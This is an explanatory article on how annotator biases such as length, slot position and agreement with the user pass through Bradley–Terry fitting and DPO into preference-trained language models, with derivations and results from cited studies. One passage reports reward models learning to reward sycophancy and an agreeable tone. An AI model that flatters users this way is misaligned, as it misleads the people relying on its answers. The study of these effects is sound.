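# How annotator biases pass through Bradley–Terry fitting into preference-trained models

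## Preference labels, the Bradley–Terry model and annotator bias

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, when the model already writes fluent text and its developers want to steer it towards answers that people find better. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI system, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The developers use many thousands of these choices to estimate a score, called a reward, for any response. They then train the language model to write responses with high rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

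Developers usually convert annotators' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the study of tournaments. It treats each choice as evidence about which response is better. But annotators may also favour the longer response, the one that agrees with the user, or the one they read first. These biases enter the labels along with judgments of quality, and can then pass into the reward and the finished model.

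### One comparison from start to finish

For example, an annotator compares two responses to the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" Response A explains in two sentences that starch recrystallises faster at low temperatures. Response B makes the same point and adds a paragraph on bread bins and freezing. The software happens to put A in the first slot on the screen and B in the second, and the annotator picks B.

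An AI annotator, or AI judge, does the same job by reading a single text that contains the prompt, both responses and an instruction to name the better one. One response has to come first in that text, so the responses occupy slots just as they do on a screen.

Developers usually keep a triple of the prompt, the "chosen" response and the "rejected" response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write it as (x, y⁺, y⁻), and the standard loss needs nothing else. The triple doesn't record the position in which each response was displayed or why the annotator preferred the chosen one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, instead use a first response, a second response and a label of +1 or −1. That format would preserve the display positions if the numbering matched them.

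The developers then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Once fitted, it can score responses that no annotator has seen. The developers use those scores to train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

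### The formula and the loss

Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of the responses in the first and second slot. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the first one wins as

P(first wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ converts log-odds into probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. So the score gap, d = r₁ − r₂, is the log-odds that the first response wins, and a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in its favor.

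The Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only relative to another reward.

In 1929, Ernst Zermelo introduced what is now called the Bradley–Terry model to estimate players' strengths from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Researchers later applied it to language models in RLHF, replacing each player's separate strength with a function that computes a score from the text of the prompt and response.

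Reward modelling needs a network to score responses because there are far too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each one. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public arena that ranks whole language models, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, a given response is typically compared with only one other, once. The network therefore has to learn from many texts what winning responses have in common, which may include accuracy and length.

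To fit the reward model, developers minimise the following loss, summed over all the records:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The table lists its value for a few gaps.

| Score gap | Probability that the higher-scored response wins | Loss if the annotator chose it | Loss if the annotator rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
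| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose the reward model starts out scoring A above B by 1. The annotator chose B, so the loss is 1.31, and the update raises B's score relative to A's. The size of this push is the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap, which equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen, here 0.73. If B had already been ahead by 2, the push would have been only 0.12. Over many labels on similar pairs, these pushes balance when the predicted win rate equals the observed one. If responses like B beat responses like A 73% of the time, the gap settles at about 1 in B's favor, whatever the reasons behind the 73%, so the fitted scores reflect annotators' biases as well as their judgments.

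### Direct preference optimization

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same loss to the policy itself. The route there starts from what RLHF tries to achieve, which is a high average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the base policy, the model as it stood before preference training. Halpern and colleagues give the policy that strikes this balance exactly:

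π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y on prompt x, and β is the optimization strength, which sets how far training may move the policy towards high reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log[π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)] + c(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in any gap. What remains is a reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities: a response has a high reward to the extent that training has made it more probable than it was. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss yields the DPO loss:

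−log σ( (1/β) · { log[π(chosen) / π_base(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π_base(rejected)] } ).

The original paper, like many since, writes β for what is 1/β here. If training has doubled the probability of B and halved that of A, the logarithms of these two changes differ by log 4, or 1.39. With β = 1, the policy then implies that B beats A 80% of the time. With β = 10, the same shift implies only 53%, so the policy would have to move much further to match a given set of labels.

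Leaving out the reward model does not remove annotator bias, because the labels and the loss are the same. The developer then has no reward model to inspect before the policy changes, although anyone with both sets of probabilities can compute the implied reward afterwards.

### Random error and bias

Sun and colleagues spell out what the formula assumes about annotators. Each response has a fixed underlying value. Each annotator perceives that value plus some personal deviation, and picks the response with the higher perceived value. If the difference between the two deviations follows a standard logistic distribution, independently from one comparison to the next, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. They call the deviation a "bias", but under their assumption it has no favoured direction, so it is random error in the ordinary sense.

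Collecting more labels reduces random error but does not remove annotator bias. Suppose that B's true Bradley–Terry score is 1 higher than A's, so that unbiased annotators would prefer B 73% of the time. With a hundred labels, B's observed share will typically fall between 64% and 82%, and with ten thousand it will typically be within a point of 73%. Now suppose that the annotators also add 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer response, regardless of its quality. As labels accumulate, B's share will approach 82% if B is longer, or 62% if A is longer.

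Random labeling errors don't average out completely. If annotators mis-click on one label in ten at random, B's share falls from 73% to 68% and the fitted gap falls from 1 to about 0.78. Such errors shrink the gap without putting the worse response ahead. A bias can put the worse response ahead if it favors that response by more than the real difference in quality.

Pooling labels from several annotators reduces random error but does little to correct a bias they share, and a majority vote can strengthen that bias. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce the votes on a pair to a single majority label. If two responses are equally good and five annotators each add 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer one, each annotator picks it 62% of the time, but the majority of their votes, if independent, favors it 72% of the time. The same concern applies to panels of AI judges.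 In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) averaged the verdicts of three frontier models from different vendors to depend less on any one of them, but they caution that the three may still share biases.

Annotators can also disagree because they want different things from a language model, which is not an error of either kind. The loss has no separate term for this disagreement. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons and an unconstrained score for each response, the fit ranks responses by their average win rate against randomly drawn rivals. A response that most people find acceptable can therefore outrank one with fewer but more enthusiastic supporters.

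### Biases of the slot and biases of the text

An annotator who favours whatever stands in the first slot has a bias that belongs to the display. One way to write it is as an extra term in the formula,

P(first chosen) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + b),

where b, the position effect, is the log-odds that the annotator adds to whichever response is in the first slot. It is negative for an annotator who favours the second. Sports statisticians have long used the same device for home-field advantage, which Fang and colleagues treat as one case of a more general Bradley–Terry model: the advantage goes with the venue, and a team loses it by playing away.

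A text-linked bias is a preference for some property of a response's text, such as length or agreement with the user, beyond what that property contributes to quality. B's extra paragraph on freezing, for example, may help someone with a loaf to store, so only the part of the preference that exceeds what this help justifies is bias. Identifying that excess requires some independent judgment of quality.

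Swapping the two responses separates the two kinds of bias. In the table's hypothetical example, A and B are equally good and the annotator has a single bias of 0.4 in log-odds.

| Annotator | B chosen when shown first | B chosen when shown second | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Favours the first slot | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Favours the longer response, B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

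Showing each response equally often in each slot cancels a bias toward one slot, but not a bias toward a feature of the text, such as length. A reward model can learn a length bias directly because length is present in the text it scores. If the model scores one response at a time, its input doesn't include the slot, so a position preference can affect the scores only indirectly.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists verbosity and position among the cues that sway language models when they grade text but are irrelevant to its quality, though the size of these effects has to be measured.

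### Comparison data in 2026

Comparisons are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer automatically against a known solution or a set of tests. For other tasks, they may write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have an AI judge decide which criteria a response meets. In the version that Plesner and colleagues use, the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on these two kinds of reward as a now-standard stage. The first kind is limited to tasks with checkable outcomes. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), automatic checks are reliable where they exist, while preference-based reward models apply broadly but need preference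 labels and can be opaque. Yang and colleagues name rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks without an automatic check.

Their own experiment gives one reason why comparisons have lasted. Practising lawyers judged an AI model's responses to 30 legal tasks, written at three deliberately different levels of quality. Pairwise choices matched the intended order 67% of the time, against 54% for rubric scores, and took less than half as long as scoring. The experiment covered only one profession, and the researchers created the quality levels by varying the prompt, so the result is suggestive but may not generalise.

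Published training recipes differ in how much they rely on comparisons. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines automatically checked rewards with RLHF. For the larger model, Super, it adds a specialised "alignment teacher", trained mainly by RLHF on a blend that includes newly collected preference data. NVIDIA then distils several such teachers into the final model, using the alignment teacher for 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) departs further from the classical pipeline by dropping reward models that output only a score. It uses rubrics for tasks that are hard to check and has the model under training act as judge, with only a small set of human annotations.

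Judges that write out an assessment before giving a verdict are called generative reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which they generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models, but NVIDIA still trained its own generative reward model on human comparisons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains such models on 164,000 preference pairs, using reinforcement learning instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences as the main signal for training a model that writes rubrics.

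Some of the newest recipes rely less on the plain Bradley–Terry reward model, but the preference labels it was built for remain in use, and they still carry whatever biases the annotators had. The newer judges can be more exposed to one of those biases, favoring a response because of its position. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes two responses together, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores and ranks them, so their order is part of its input.

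## Why the fitted reward reproduces whatever predicts the labels

The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the probability the reward model gives to each choice the annotators made, not on why they made it. To minimize the loss, the reward model has to predict choices that come from bias as well as those that come from good judgment.

### The scores that minimise the loss

Suppose that annotators choose the first response in some pair with probability p, and that the reward model gives this outcome the probability q. The expected loss on the pair is

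L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The loss has derivative −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) with respect to q, which is zero only at q = p, and the loss rises on either side. The score gap that minimizes the loss is therefore log(p/(1 − p)), the annotators' log-odds. This result holds regardless of what determines p.

The annotators in the earlier example would choose B 73% of the time on quality alone, but they choose it 82% of the time when it is also longer. A reward model that predicts 82% has an expected loss of 0.475 on this pair, while one that predicts the unbiased 73% has an expected loss of 0.496. Training therefore moves the model away from the score that better reflects quality.

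A real reward model computes every score from the text with a single network, so it can't fit each pair separately. Sun and colleagues study a multilayer perceptron, a simple feed-forward network, that takes a numerical embedding of the text as input. They prove that if the true reward is smooth enough and training gets close to the lowest achievable loss, the predicted probabilities and score gaps still approach the true ones over most of the embedding space as comparisons accumulate. Their bound on the error in a gap contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for an even pair and about 21 for a pair that one response wins 95% of the time, so lopsided pairs are harder to score precisely.

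The "true" reward in this theorem is the one that generated the choices, and the theorem treats annotators' deviations from it as random error. If the annotators share a preference for longer text, the "true" reward is quality plus a length bonus, and the theorem still applies provided that this sum is also a smooth function of the text. More data then brings the fitted reward closer to the biased sum.

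### The feature-matching condition

A linear reward shows what the fit does to each feature. Let φ be a list of numbers that describe a response, such as its length and whether it is correct, and let r = w·φ, where w holds one weight per feature. Bradley–Terry fitting then becomes ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. Sun and colleagues trace this linear version of the model to work by Springall in 1973.

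Write Δφ for the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let y be 1 if the annotator chose the first and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the loss on one comparison with respect to w is Δφ(σ(w·Δφ) − y). At the minimum these terms sum to zero over the dataset:

Σ Δφ (y − σ(w·Δφ)) = 0.

This is one equation per feature. Doubling it and rearranging gives a form that is easier to interpret:

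Σ (φ_winner − φ_loser) = Σ (2σ(w·Δφ) − 1) Δφ.

The left side is the total amount by which chosen responses exceeded rejected ones on each feature. The right side is the total that the fitted model predicts for the same pairs. If the chosen responses are 40 words longer than the rejected ones on average, the fitted model must predict an average lead of 40 words. The same is true of correctness, bullet points or agreement with the user, if the model has a feature for it. Because the equations all hold at once, the weight on length only has to account for the part of the 40-word lead that the other features leave unexplained.

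Many reward models are deep networks whose score is a linear function of the last hidden layer. In these models, the same equations hold for that layer's activations once training has converged.

Now take 1,000 pairs in which both responses are equally correct and the longer one wins 620 times. Give the model a single feature, equal to 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter, and subtract the shorter from the longer so that Δφ is 1 in every pair. The condition becomes 620 = 1,000 σ(w), which gives

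w = ln(620/380) ≈ 0.49.

The standard error is √(1/620 + 1/380), or about 0.065, so the data are compatible with weights from about 0.36 to 0.62. With a million pairs in the same proportion, the standard error falls to about 0.002 and the estimate stays at 0.49. The extra 999,000 labels only make the estimate of the annotators' preference more precise.

Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Some of the longer responses may contain a useful caveat, in which case the annotators had a good reason for part of the 0.49. The fit gives length the same weight whether or not they had a good reason.

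Length is one of several features that can enter a reward this way. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the features that reward models exploit because they correlate with human preference labels.

### Weight decay, early stopping and limited capacity

Training in practice usually stops short of the exact minimum, and one might hope that this weakens biases. Weight decay, for instance, adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which changes the condition to

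Σ Δφ (y − σ(w·Δφ)) = λw.

The fitted lead of winners over losers is now smaller than the observed one. With λ = 100 in the example above, the weight on length drops from 0.49 to about 0.35. But if the correct response wins 730 of a separate 1,000 pairs that differ only in correctness, the same penalty cuts the weight on correctness from 0.99 to about 0.68. Both weights fall by roughly 30%, so length keeps about the same influence relative to correctness. With a million pairs, this penalty would barely change either weight.

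Weight decay can create a bias that the annotators don't have. Suppose they respond only to quality, with a weight of 1, and quality and length have a correlation of 0.9 across pairs. Without a penalty, the fit recovers weights of 1 for quality and 0 for length. If the penalty's curvature is one tenth of the loss's curvature along each feature, and score gaps are small enough for a linear approximation, the weights become about 0.73 and 0.23. Because the features are so strongly correlated, splitting the weight between them changes the predictions little but makes the sum of squared weights much smaller.

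Early stopping has a similar effect. Training starts with all weights at zero, so the model gives every outcome a 50% probability, and the first update moves each weight in proportion to how far winners exceed losers on that feature, on average. In the same example, this gives length 0.9 times as much weight as quality. Later updates reverse this slowly. Under the linear approximation, plain gradient descent adjusts the difference between the two weights 19 times more slowly than their sum.

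Limited capacity has less predictable effects. A small reward model may fail to detect a subtle appeal to the user's politics, in which case it can't reward that appeal directly, but it may also fail to detect factual accuracy. If annotators always choose the accurate response, and that response is the longer one 62% of the time, a model with length as its only feature will again fit a weight of 0.49, even though none of the annotators care about length.

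### Spurious features under correct labels

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that correct labels are not generally enough to keep irrelevant features out of the reward, even with unlimited data. They divide features into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, which only correlate with preferences in the training data. They assume that changing only the spurious features would not change people's preferences.

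The theorem concerns DPO with a log-linear policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ), where φ is a fixed set of features. DPO then reduces to logistic regression on feature differences, and the same analysis covers a linear reward model. The formula for the optimum also assumes that score gaps stay small, so that σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4. The error in this approximation is below 0.02 for gaps up to 1 and below 0.12 for gaps up to 2.

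Let Δφ now always mean winner minus loser. Write μ for its average and Σ for the average of the matrix ΔφΔφᵀ, which records how the feature differences vary together. In terms of the reward weights w, the optimum satisfies

Σw = 2μ.

With just one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length, this is easy to solve. Scale both so that their mean squared difference is 1. Let ρ be the mean product of the two differences, and let m_quality and m_length be the winners' average leads. Then

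w_length = 2 (m_length − ρ · m_quality) / (1 − ρ²).

The paper's two channels are the two terms in the bracket. Mean spurious bias is the winners' average lead on the spurious feature, and correlation leakage comes from that feature's association with the causal one. Moya and colleagues prove that if either the lead or the association is nonzero, the optimal weight on spurious features is "generically" nonzero, meaning it is zero only when the two terms cancel exactly. The table applies the formula to winners with an average quality lead of 0.2.

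| Association between quality and length (ρ) | Winners' average lead in length | Fitted weight on quality | Fitted weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The weight can be negative, as in the second row. Better responses tend to be longer, but the winners in that row are no longer than the losers. Annotators who dislike length would produce this pattern.

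The zero in the third row matters more than the word "generically" suggests. It occurs when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula on quality alone and the model has an accurate feature for quality. Winners are then longer only to the extent that better responses tend to be longer, so m_length equals ρ · m_quality. The zero doesn't depend on small gaps, because the model can match the annotators' probabilities exactly with no weight on length. If no feature duplicates the others, no other weights can match them.

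Correct labels therefore produce spurious weight at the optimum only if the reward model lacks a causal feature or measures it with error, or if the annotators' win rates depart from the logistic curve. At least one of these conditions probably holds in most real reward modelling, so the paper's practical warning still applies.

One linear simulation used five causal features, five spurious features and 10,000 comparisons. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula, using only the causal features. The spurious weights rose early, overshot the predicted value and then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 updates. Moya and colleagues attribute the excess to score gaps that had become too large for their approximation to hold. One would also expect this rise and slow decline if the true optimum were zero and training had not yet reached it.

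Another of their linear runs is harder to explain. Its labels also depended only on the causal features, but with up to 50,000 training pairs, accuracy stayed just below chance when the spurious features changed sign at test time. A model with accurate causal features should have done better.

They also trained a small neural network on data with a hidden quality variable. Its inputs were causal features with a noise scale of 1.0 and a shortcut feature with a noise scale of 0.15, so the shortcut tracked quality much more closely. When the shortcut's correlation with quality reversed, accuracy fell to about 25%, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. The shortcut was the best evidence of quality in the training data, so relying on it was the right way to lower the loss.

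They also fine-tuned a small open language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to pick the better of two hotels for a given traveller. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which hotel was better, and the ordinary training labels always picked that hotel. The data generator also gave better hotels newer buildings, larger lobbies and more employees, none of which counted towards quality. The trained model was right 92% of the time on similar pairs, 74% when these extra attributes no longer tracked quality, and 64% when the relationship reversed. This is good evidence that a model trained on correct labels can still depend on irrelevant attributes, but it comes from one small model and synthetic data in which those attributes tracked quality very closely.

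A spurious weight does not harm predictions while the correlation lasts. In the 620-of-1,000 example, the expected loss is 0.664 as long as the longer response keeps winning 62% of the time. If the shorter one starts to win 62% instead, the loss rises to 0.782, which is worse than the 0.693 from giving each response a 50% chance. More pairs from the original source would not prevent this. Moya and colleagues split the error at deployment into an estimation part, which shrinks with more data, and a part caused by the shift, which does not. They propose adding pairs of equally good responses to the training set.

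### What comparisons can and cannot identify

We can also use causal inference to ask when a reward model has learned the right thing. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the prompt and two responses as a treatment given to an annotator, and the label as the outcome. The annotator would make some choice for every possible pair, but the data contain only the choices for pairs the annotator saw. Predicting which response the annotator would choose if one were more concise means estimating one of the missing choices.

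Observed win rates identify these effects when three conditions hold. The recorded label must be the choice the annotator would make for that pair (consistency). Nothing unrecorded may influence both which texts annotators see and what they prefer (unconfoundedness). Every combination of texts must have some chance of appearing (positivity). The observed log-odds then determine the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, but not the absolute level of either reward, because the predictions depend only on differences.

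No dataset contains more than a tiny share of possible responses, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply the positivity condition to a smaller set of underlying factors, such as correctness and tone, instead of to texts. They assume that these factors capture everything that affects the reward. If two factors always occur together, even unlimited data cannot separate their effects. If they are strongly but imperfectly correlated, their effects can in principle be identified, but estimating them takes many more comparisons. In a linear model with small gaps, the number needed for a given precision grows as 1/(1 − ρ²). Compared with uncorrelated factors, that is about 5 times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as many at 0.99.

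Their experiment with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses with AI-generated ratings, shows how large this harm can be. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and derived every label from it. They trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on datasets with different correlations between the two factors.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the factors conflict |
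|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on similar pairs would see accuracy fall by less than two points, but it fell by almost seven on test pairs where the factors correlated negatively. Across all of UltraFeedback the correlation is 0.63, so the problem is not limited to artificially extreme cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe it as a statistical difficulty that infinite data would in principle remove. This is compatible with the theorem about spurious weight because they assume that all the relevant factors are available to be learned.

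Confounding is harder to fix. When people write their own prompts and then judge the answers, their prompts and preferences may vary together. Medical experts, for example, may ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers. To study this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each group on its own kind of prompt. An extended version added synthetic labels for the missing combinations of objective and prompt type. They trained three reward models that accounted for the labeller's objective. When each objective always appeared with the same prompt type in training, all three models had an accuracy just below 55% on unseen combinations. Mixing the combinations during training raised accuracy, and so did a network designed to keep the objective separate from its representation of the text.

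Randomly assigning prompts and responses would remove this confounding but still would not distinguish bias from quality. Suppose developers lengthen a random half of their responses without adding content, and annotators choose the lengthened versions more often. This shows that length affects their choices. Under Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's framework, length is then a causal factor that an accurate model of the annotators' preferences should include. Moya and colleagues define a causal feature as one that determines true quality, so under their definition the same taste for length would be spurious. To decide that the taste is unwarranted, developers need a judgment of quality from outside the comparisons.

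### What the reward model cannot represent

The structure of the reward model excludes some kinds of bias, even though the loss doesn't filter them out. A standard reward model scores each response separately and subtracts one score from the other, so swapping the responses always reverses the sign of the gap, as Sun and colleagues note. A constant bonus for whichever response comes first would keep its sign after the swap, so no difference of scores can express it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention a preference for the response on the left as a case where the usual assumption of one reward function for both responses fails.

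If annotators are more generous towards every answer to a friendly question, that effect also cancels in the subtraction because it depends only on the prompt. A bias that depends on both the prompt and the response does not cancel. For example, if annotators favour length strongly in explanations but hardly at all in summaries, a reward model that receives the prompt can learn this pattern.

Scoring each response separately also prevents the reward model from representing cyclic preferences. Annotators who attend to a different feature in each pair might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, each response wins half of its comparisons, so the best fit gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair.

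These restrictions, which come from the model's inputs and form, only prevent a bias from affecting the scores directly. Annotators may see which company's system wrote each response and favour one company. The reward model doesn't receive the company's name, but it does receive the text, so if that company's system has a recognisable style, the fit can give the style a positive weight. A preference for a slot can also affect the scores indirectly when one kind of response occupies that slot more often.

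## What happens to a position preference in the fit

When a reward model scores each response alone, how much of an annotator's position preference reaches it depends on which responses occupied which slots.

In terms of the score gap d and the position effect b, the choice formula is

P(first wins) = σ(d + b).

Davidson and Beaver added an order term of this kind to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977, and researchers still use it to keep presentation order from affecting their estimates. *LLMAdBench* (2026) includes one when estimating which of four places in a chatbot's response people prefer for an advertisement. Its model also allows for ties, and without them it reduces to the formula above.

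The standard reward-modelling loss has no such term, so a single fitted gap has to serve for both orders.

### Three arrangements of the same responses

Suppose annotators compare two kinds of response, A and B, perhaps from two language models whose styles the reward model can tell apart. A is better by d = 0.5, and the annotators have a position effect of b = 0.4. A then wins σ(0.9) = 71.1% of the comparisons in which it comes first and σ(0.1) = 52.5% of those in which it comes second.

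The fitted gap matches A's overall win rate, which is a weighted average of these two figures. If A comes first in 80% of pairs, the average is 0.8 × 71.1% + 0.2 × 52.5% = 67.4%, or 0.73 in log-odds. The table repeats the calculation for other arrangements and for two kinds of response that are equally good.

| Share of pairs with A first | A's win rate when d = 0.5 | Fitted gap when d = 0.5 | Fitted gap when d = 0 |
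|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71.1% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 67.4% | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 61.8% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 20% | 56.2% | 0.25 | −0.24 |
| 0% | 52.5% | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The position effect passes into the reward unchanged only if A always occupies the same slot. If A comes first in 80% of pairs, most of the effect remains. Even when the two kinds are equally good, this imbalance produces a fitted gap of 0.24, and the reward model will learn to score whatever in the text distinguishes A from B accordingly. For small gaps and small position effects, the fitted gap is roughly d + (2f − 1)b, where d is the true gap, b is the position effect, and f is the share of pairs with A first.

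The order in which responses are shown can also reverse the ranking. If A were better by only 0.3 and always came second, the fitted gap would be −0.1 and the policy would learn to write like B.

When A always comes first, recording the order doesn't help, because the true gap d and the position effect b enter the data only as a sum. A true gap of 0.9 with no position effect would produce the same labels. If some pairs appear in the other order, a developer who recorded the order can separate the two. The gap d is half the sum of the two log-odds, 0.9 and 0.1, and b is half their difference. A developer who has kept only the chosen and rejected responses can't do this calculation.

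The order has to be balanced within each type of prompt that the reward model can distinguish, not just across all pairs. Suppose A comes first on every factual prompt and second on every creative one, with equal numbers of each. A then comes first in half of all pairs, but a reward model that takes the prompt as input can still fit a gap of 0.90 on factual prompts and 0.10 on creative ones.

### Why balanced order still shrinks the gaps

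Balanced order removes the advantage that either kind of response gains from its slot. It also leaves the fitted gap at 0.48 instead of 0.50. That loss is negligible here because b is small, but it grows quickly with b.

In balanced order, a response that is better by d wins at the average of its two rates,

m(d) = ½ [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)].

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives what happens to this average when the responses are close in quality. For two equally good responses, let D be the probability that the annotator chooses the one in the first slot minus the probability of choosing the one in the second. Then D = 2σ(b) − 1 = tanh(b/2).

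At d = 0 the average m is exactly ½, so neither response gains. The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), which takes the same value at b and at −b. Since σ(b) = (1 + D)/2, that slope is (1 − D²)/4, and m(d) rises at this rate as d moves away from zero. To convert a small change in probability near ½ into log-odds, multiply by 4. The result is

fitted gap ≈ (1 − D²) · d.

With b = 0.4, D is 0.197 and the factor is 0.96, which gives the 0.48 in the table. An annotator who picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has D = 0.8, and the fitted gaps shrink to 36% of their true size. The direction of the preference makes no difference because D is squared.

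Such an annotator mostly follows the slot, so their choices carry little information about the responses. When the responses are nearly equal in quality, the effect on the fit is the same as if an unbiased annotator had mis-clicked on 32% of the comparisons. The shrinkage arises because the fit averages probabilities instead of log-odds. Statisticians call the general phenomenon non-collapsibility. In a logistic model, averaging over one influence changes the estimated strength of another, even when the two are independent. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the ranking by average win rate described earlier also applies when a "hidden context" affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. A slot that the reward model can't see is one such context.

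The factor 1 − D² is exact only in the limit of equal quality. For any gap, a little algebra gives

fitted gap = d − ln[(1 + eᵈ cosh b) / (eᵈ + cosh b)],

where cosh b is the average of eᵇ and e⁻ᵇ.

| True gap | Fitted gap, b = 0.4 (D = 0.20) | Fitted gap, b = 1 (D = 0.46) | Fitted gap, b = 2.2 (D = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.67 | 0.93 |
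| 4 | 3.92 | 3.58 | 2.56 |

The fit shrinks large gaps by a smaller proportion than small ones. With b = 2.2, a gap of 0.5 shrinks by nearly two thirds and a gap of 4 by about one third. The reduction never exceeds ln(cosh b), which is about 1.5 here. A clear difference in quality can override even a strong slot preference and so show up in the annotator's choices.

Because the shrinkage varies with the gap, no set of scores may fit the data exactly when the position effect is strong. For example, if three responses are spaced 1 apart and b = 2.2, the comparisons between neighbours imply a fitted gap of 0.39 for each pair, and therefore 0.78 between the outer two. Direct comparisons of the outer two imply a gap of 0.93, so the fitted gap falls between these values.

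Balancing the order still matters far more than this residual shrinkage. Liu and colleagues prove that, when the position effect b is small, balancing the order removes the error proportional to b and leaves only error proportional to b². They also calculate the effect of a modest imbalance, with b = 1, the better response first in 40% of comparisons, and true gaps spread evenly between 0 and 1. The fitted slope is 0.528 of its true value, compared with about 0.80 for an even split. Under the 40:60 split, a response that is better by less than about 0.23 loses more often than it wins.

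### Evidence from AI judges

Liu and colleagues studied leaderboards in which several AI judges compare the outputs of competing language models. Some ranking methods give each judge a "sensitivity", a number that multiplies every quality gap and is commonly read as a measure of the judge's reliability. If the method ignores position, the formula predicts that a judge with a strong position preference will seem insensitive to quality. The team tested this prediction on 35,839 judgments by 18 AI judges, covering 45 candidate models and 990 questions.

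They used 594 of the questions to estimate the candidates' scores and each judge's position effect. They used 198 other questions to estimate each judge's sensitivity with and without the position effect. The ratio of the two estimates should be close to 1 − D², and it was. The correlation between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios was 0.99, and on average the observed ratio was 1.03 times the predicted one (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.08).

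Sensitivity rose for 14 of the 15 judges in this comparison once the fit included position, although the confidence interval for the increase excluded zero for only six. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity, for example, rose from 0.36 to 0.67.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Thirteen of the 15 predicted ratios lie above 0.77, so the correlation depends heavily on the other two judges, whose slot preferences are much stronger. Liu and colleagues also had to leave out the three judges with the strongest slot preferences (D between 0.90 and 0.94), because their estimated sensitivity was zero in one of the fits. The test compares one fit with another, because a real judge's true sensitivity is unknown. It is still good evidence that the additive position effect describes these judges well enough for the formula to work at moderate values of D.

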